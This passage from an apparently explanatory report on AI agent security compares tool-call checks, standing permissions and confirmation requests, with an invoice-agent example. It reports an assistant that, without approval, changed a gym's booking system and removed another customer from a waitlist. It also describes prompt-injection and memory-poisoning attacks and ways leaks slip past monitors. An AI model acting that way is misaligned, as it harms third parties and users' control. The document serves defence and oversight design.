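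Zhu and colleagues avoid writing most of the rules by using the services' documentation. But somebody still has to match each connector's tools to the methods behind them, because the names often differ. MiniScope also assumes that a tool does what its documentation describes. If that is false for one service, the others remain protected.

MiniScope and Progent both leave doubtful expansions of an agent's access to the user. Zhu and colleagues assume that users make legitimate decisions, although they admit that people may approve broad requests or overlook subtle risks. The low refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests that relying on users' decisions is a serious weakness. A request that appears only when the agent needs new access might get more attention than one of 50 routine requests, but MiniScope's simulation didn't test that. Shi and colleagues tested an attack that exploits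 users' mistakes and report that Progent still kept many attempts from succeeding. Even a user who approves every expansion benefits from the limits already in the rules.

Developers also have to install these checks. For toolkits that lack them by default, Mellafe Zuvic offers a control called SCOPEGATE, which refuses a call unless it can confirm that the call is authorized. Progent can run inside an agent's software or as a proxy between the agent and its tools. In tests with LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands, it reduced successful attacks to around 1%. The proxy is easier to add because it doesn't require changes to the agent, but it can't check calls to built-in tools that don't pass through it.

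### Effects and sequences that a check can miss

A rule about tool calls cannot stop a leak that involves no tool call, as in EchoLeak. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the agent's text and attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, if an agent may buy any suitable printer, text planted by a seller could make it choose a worse one without breaking the rules.

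Checks can also misjudge a call if a tool does more than its inputs show. Progent can't distinguish a connector that saves a file and secretly sends a copy elsewhere from one that only saves it. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that work closer to a tool's effects, including ceLLMate, which intercepts the web requests that a browser makes, and AgentBound, which confines the programs that run MCP servers. These could stop a local connector from contacting an unknown address, but they can't control what a company does with a file on its own servers.

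Zhou and Zhang list several other approaches to checking sequences of calls. ToolFence checks where sensitive inputs come from and whether calls stay within a budget, while VIGIL checks the order of calls and how values move between them. Such systems can connect only the calls they monitor. If an agent reads a contract through a monitored connector and sends it through an unmonitored tool, the record includes only the read.

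Most of this memory also ends with the session. Muruaga assumes that an attacker can't operate across sessions, so part of the gap that Surapani and colleagues identified in limits on totals remains. If an invoice agent has a limit of one message per session and starts a new session every Friday, it could send 52 wrong messages a year without exceeding that limit.

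## Choosing between a standing permission and a confirmation

Most checks that run outside the model are still research systems. The owner of an ordinary account has only a few settings, and must decide for each kind of action whether to approve it in advance or be asked each time. A single choice for the whole agent rarely fits, because searching a mailbox and messaging a stranger carry very different risks.

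### Properties of an action that bear on the choice

A mistake matters less if somebody can undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible. The owner can therefore let the agent write drafts but keep the sending to themselves. Saving an invoice is also reversible, as long as the tool can't overwrite an existing file.

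Tomašev and colleagues also consider how easy the result is to verify. On Friday the owner can compare the invoices in the folder with those in the mailbox and delete any that don't belong. When mistakes are easy to find and undo, a check afterwards can replace approval beforehand.

Nobody can take back data once an agent has given it to someone who didn't have it, whether by sending a message, sharing a folder or searching through an unfamiliar company's connector.

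The action may also affect people who never agreed to it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, discusses a case that ABC News reported in August. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. Without approval, the assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. Asking the user to confirm might have stopped the removal, but the user stood to gain from it, and the other customer would have had no say. The gym's system should have refused the change.

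When an action happens 40 times a week, confirmation requests take up time and soon become routine, so a standing permission with a written limit works better. But a small error repeated each time would produce 2,080 wrong files a year. For an action that happens twice a year, such as changing a supplier's bank details, a standing permission saves almost no time.

The last property is whether the agent has just read text from a stranger. An agent that has seen only the owner's request has had less chance to pick up planted instructions. The invoice agent nearly always reads suppliers' text before it saves or sends anything, so the owner should assume that planted instructions may influence every later call. Meta's Rule of Two supports the same caution.

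| Action | Main risk | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Search the owner's mailbox | The agent sees more than the task needs | Standing permission, limited to invoices if possible |
| Save a new file in the invoice folder | Clutter or a wrong file | Standing permission, with a weekly check |
| Search through an unfamiliar company's connector | The query discloses private data | Confirmation, or no connection |
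| Send a message outside the business | A disclosure that nobody can reverse | Confirmation |
| Change a supplier's bank details | A payment to the wrong party | Confirmation |

### A rough test of whether asking is worthwhile

Let *p* be the chance that a call is unwanted, *d* the chance that the owner refuses an unwanted call, *H* the harm it would do, and *c* the cost of answering one request. Ignoring the cost of refusing a harmless call by mistake, asking is worthwhile if

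*p* · *d* · *H* > *c*.

Suppose the owner's time is worth €40 an hour and a request takes 33.2 seconds to read, so *c* is about €0.37. If one message in 1,000 is unwanted and the owner would catch half of those, asking is worth the cost when an unwanted message does more than about €740 of harm on average. A leaked contract could easily cost that much. A duplicate invoice takes perhaps a minute to delete, so asking about each save would cost far more than the harm it prevented.

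The value of *d* is uncertain. If it equals the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold would rise to about €2,700. Approval fatigue could raise the threshold further, so asking the owner to confirm harmless reads could make confirmation requests for messages less effective.

### Three policies for one invoice agent

Suppose the business has grown and the agent now works every day, making 200 tool calls in a typical week: 150 reads of the mailbox and file store, 40 saves to the invoice folder, and 10 messages to the accountant and to suppliers whose invoices contain errors. The provider grants allow the agent to read and write all files, and to read and send mail.

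The owner could confirm every call, allow everything, or give a seven-day permission for reads and saves to that folder while confirming each outgoing message.

| | Ask every time | Allow everything | Seven-day permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a week | 200 | 0 | 10 |
| Weekly time at 33.2 seconds each | 1 hour 51 minutes | None | 5.5 minutes |
| Requests a year | 10,400 | 0 | 520 |
| Weekly calls without a request | 0 | 200 | 190 |

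The seven-day permission removes 95% of the confirmation requests, but none of those about outgoing messages. Renewing it would add one request a week to the ten that remain.

Now suppose one supplier's invoice contains planted text that tells the agent to find the company's contracts and email them to an outside address.

**Ask every time.** The owner must approve each call before the agent can search for the contracts, open them or send them. This gives the owner at least three chances to notice the attack, but the requests arrive among about 200 others. If the owner approves them all, the attack can do as much damage as it could without confirmations. The owner has no standing approval to withdraw in the assistant, and refusing one request stops only that call. To end the agent's access, the owner has to revoke the provider grants.

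If the owner allows everything, the agent can read and send the contracts, and also overwrite files, without asking the owner. Changing the setting later restores the confirmation requests, though on some platforms a session that is already running may keep its old permissions. Revoking the provider grants stops further calls once the services reject the tokens. Neither step retrieves contracts already sent. If the owner forgets about the agent, it could make another 10,400 calls over the next year without requesting confirmation.

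**Seven-day permission.** The agent can still find and open the contracts without the owner seeing it, because the permission covers all reads. It can't email them until the owner approves a request showing the unfamiliar address, one of about ten requests that week. It could also save a copy in the invoice folder, which would disclose the contracts if the accountant or anyone else can open that folder. Unapproved reads and saves stop when the owner withdraws the permission, or within seven days if the owner forgets.

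The seven-day policy has other weak points. Planted text could lead the agent to put one supplier's prices in a message to another supplier, whose address would look familiar. The agent could also leak data through a search query or an image in its answer, without requesting to send a message. If only the assistant enforces the seven-day limit, a stolen token would keep working after the permission expired.

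The owner can reduce the damage without adding any requests by giving the agent a separate mailbox for invoices and access to only one folder. The agent then could not open the contracts under any of the three policies. With that change, the seven-day permission looks like the best of the three for this business. Asking every time would be safer only if the owner really read all 200 requests each week.

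Neither ChatGPT nor Claude offers this exact policy. A Claude Team account in manual mode could produce the same ten requests a week, but without the end date or the limit to one folder. ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" would produce 50 requests a week, for the 40 saves and the 10 messages, which would take about 28 minutes to read.

### Guidance from six government agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises governments, critical infrastructure and industry to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May 2026 as joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026).

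Read strictly, this would rule out an agent connected to the owner's main mailbox, whatever the approval policy. A separate mailbox for invoices comes closer to complying. The agencies also tell organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work. An ordinary program that saves attachments from known suppliers could do part of the invoice job, and planted text couldn't give it new instructions.

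The agencies' advice on permissions fits the seven-day policy better than "Always allow". They recommend limiting access to only the resources, operations and time a job needs, with credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also warn about stale "allow" decisions, where software checks an agent's rights once at start-up and keeps relying on the result. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer support system. The agent still relies on stored authorization decisions, so the attacker can use it to reach sensitive account functions.

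To prevent this, the agencies want software to verify authorization for every request, but a person doesn't have to answer each one. In the invoice example, software could check all 190 reads and saves against the seven-day permission without interrupting the owner.

The agencies require a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Their examples of high-impact actions are system resets, deleting critical records and "network egress" (data leaving the organisation's network). All ten of the invoice agent's messages would therefore need approval.

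It is less clear how automatic review fits this advice. The reviewer that decides which calls to refer to a person is a model, though separate from the agent. The agencies recommend that a second agent check new tasks against policy, and they accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions. For high-stakes actions they want a person's approval as well. An organisation could follow this by requiring confirmation for a fixed list of actions and using automatic review for the rest. But several agents built on the same model might make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

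The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. But they don't discuss approval fatigue or how often people approve harmful requests, which the experiments suggest is a serious problem. An organisation could follow the advice on human approval by sending every high-impact action to one busy employee, and still get little protection.

They also recommend regular tests of whether an agent can get around its safeguards, including human approval, and such tests could help. A company could occasionally add a harmless test request that staff should refuse, and record whether they do. It would need more than a few tests, because even if staff refused ten out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true refusal rate would extend down to about 69%.

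In its notice about the gym, the Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to have a person review, approve and monitor the agent's actions, particularly those that involve outside services or other people. Anyone who connects a mailbox so that an agent can work unattended already departs from this advice.

### OWASP's list of risks for agents

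OWASP, a community led by a nonprofit foundation, publishes widely used lists of security risks. OWASP (2025) released its list for AI agents on 9 December 2025, after working with more than 100 experts. Five of the ten risks bear most directly on approvals:

| Risk | How it can arise when an agent has permission to act |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted text gives the agent a new aim |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses an approved tool for a harmful purpose |
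| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses access that the requester doesn't have |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Somebody tampers with a connector that the user has approved |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | An attacker gets a person to approve a harmful action |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack. It describes the last risk in the table as the risk that confident, polished explanations will mislead people into approving harmful actions.

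*Agentic Security*, a presentation by Sotiropoulos (2026), gives an example from a finance department. An attacker plants false information in an assistant's memory. The assistant then reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and an employee approves the fraudulent payment. Sotiropoulos recommends per-action approval as one way to constrain agents, along with strict limits on tools and isolated environments.

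Human approval is therefore both a safeguard and a target for attackers. The two positions are compatible if the employee can judge the payment without relying on the agent's description of it. The approval request could show the bank details from the actual tool call next to those from the last genuine payment. But if Sotiropoulos's advice means a request for every tool call, the invoice agent's owner would again receive 200 requests a week.

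Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* links trust exploitation to controls that prevent leaks of sensitive data and detect risky interactions. These controls work even when the employee isn't paying attention. They might stop a confidential file from leaving the company, but a fraudulent payment may contain no confidential data.

OWASP's list also includes memory poisoning, in which false information or planted instructions stay in an agent's memory and influence later tasks. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini that affected its behaviour weeks later. When a seven-day permission lapses, the agent's memory isn't cleared. If the owner renews the permission every Monday, text planted in March could still influence a message in April, so the owner should also review or delete what the agent has stored.

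### Who should bear the burden

Privacy International objects to AI companies leaving users to manage the risks of connectors. It quotes Anthropic's advice to watch Claude and stop it if it accesses data unexpectedly, and a similar warning from OpenAI. Privacy International argues that having to watch an agent conflicts with the promise of a tool that takes care of everyday tasks, and that the industry should not sell agents that can change data in other services until it has settled who bears the risk.

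This objection is strong for anything users can't reasonably check. The owner of the invoice agent can recognise the accountant's address, but can't tell whether the app will load a hidden image or how long a mail service will accept a revoked token. Watching all 200 calls would also use up much of the time the agent saves. But the owner still has to make some decisions, because only the owner knows which suppliers should receive a message.

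Anthropic makes the vendors' case for fewer requests by arguing that automatic review is safer than what most users do now. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* describes similar habits, with many developers running coding agents on automatic acceptance. Vendors benefit commercially from agents that interrupt less, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. In the invoice example, requesting confirmation for 150 reads protects the owner very little.

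Automatic review moves much of the checking from the user to the vendor, which answers part of Privacy International's objection. It doesn't settle who pays for the damage when the check fails, for example when the reviewer lets a contract go to a stranger and the business loses it.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents an economic model in which the company that provides an agent gains only part of the benefit of reducing a risk, because some of the harm would fall on others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better check costs the company €60,000 a year and prevents €100,000 of harm, of which only €20,000 would fall on the company. The check prevents more harm than it costs, but the company would lose €40,000 a year by paying for it. Making the company liable for more of the harm would give it more reason to pay for the check.

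Zhang and Xu ask who should control whether an agent may use a person's account. If the service decides, it can protect its systems, but it can also block useful agents to protect its own business. If the user alone decides, the agent's provider may spend too little on safety. They propose certified delegation, under which the service couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but could still block agents that don't meet the standard. The requirements would include explicit authorization by the user, the ability to revoke it, auditable records, and limits on how much data the agent uses.

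Zhang and Xu propose a way to allocate rights and support it with a model and illustrative simulations, but existing law may differ. They use "scope-limited" to mean that the agent can't exceed the user's own permissions, so even an invoice agent that can read the owner's entire mailbox would qualify. Their limits on data use, and their refusal to protect agents that expose other people's data outside the authorised task, come closer to what the owner needs.

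The requirement for explicit authorization could still affect how companies design standing permissions. A seven-day permission that names the folder and the allowed actions would probably meet it. An "Always allow" permission that also covers actions an app adds later is harder to call explicit, because the user agreed to it before those actions existed.
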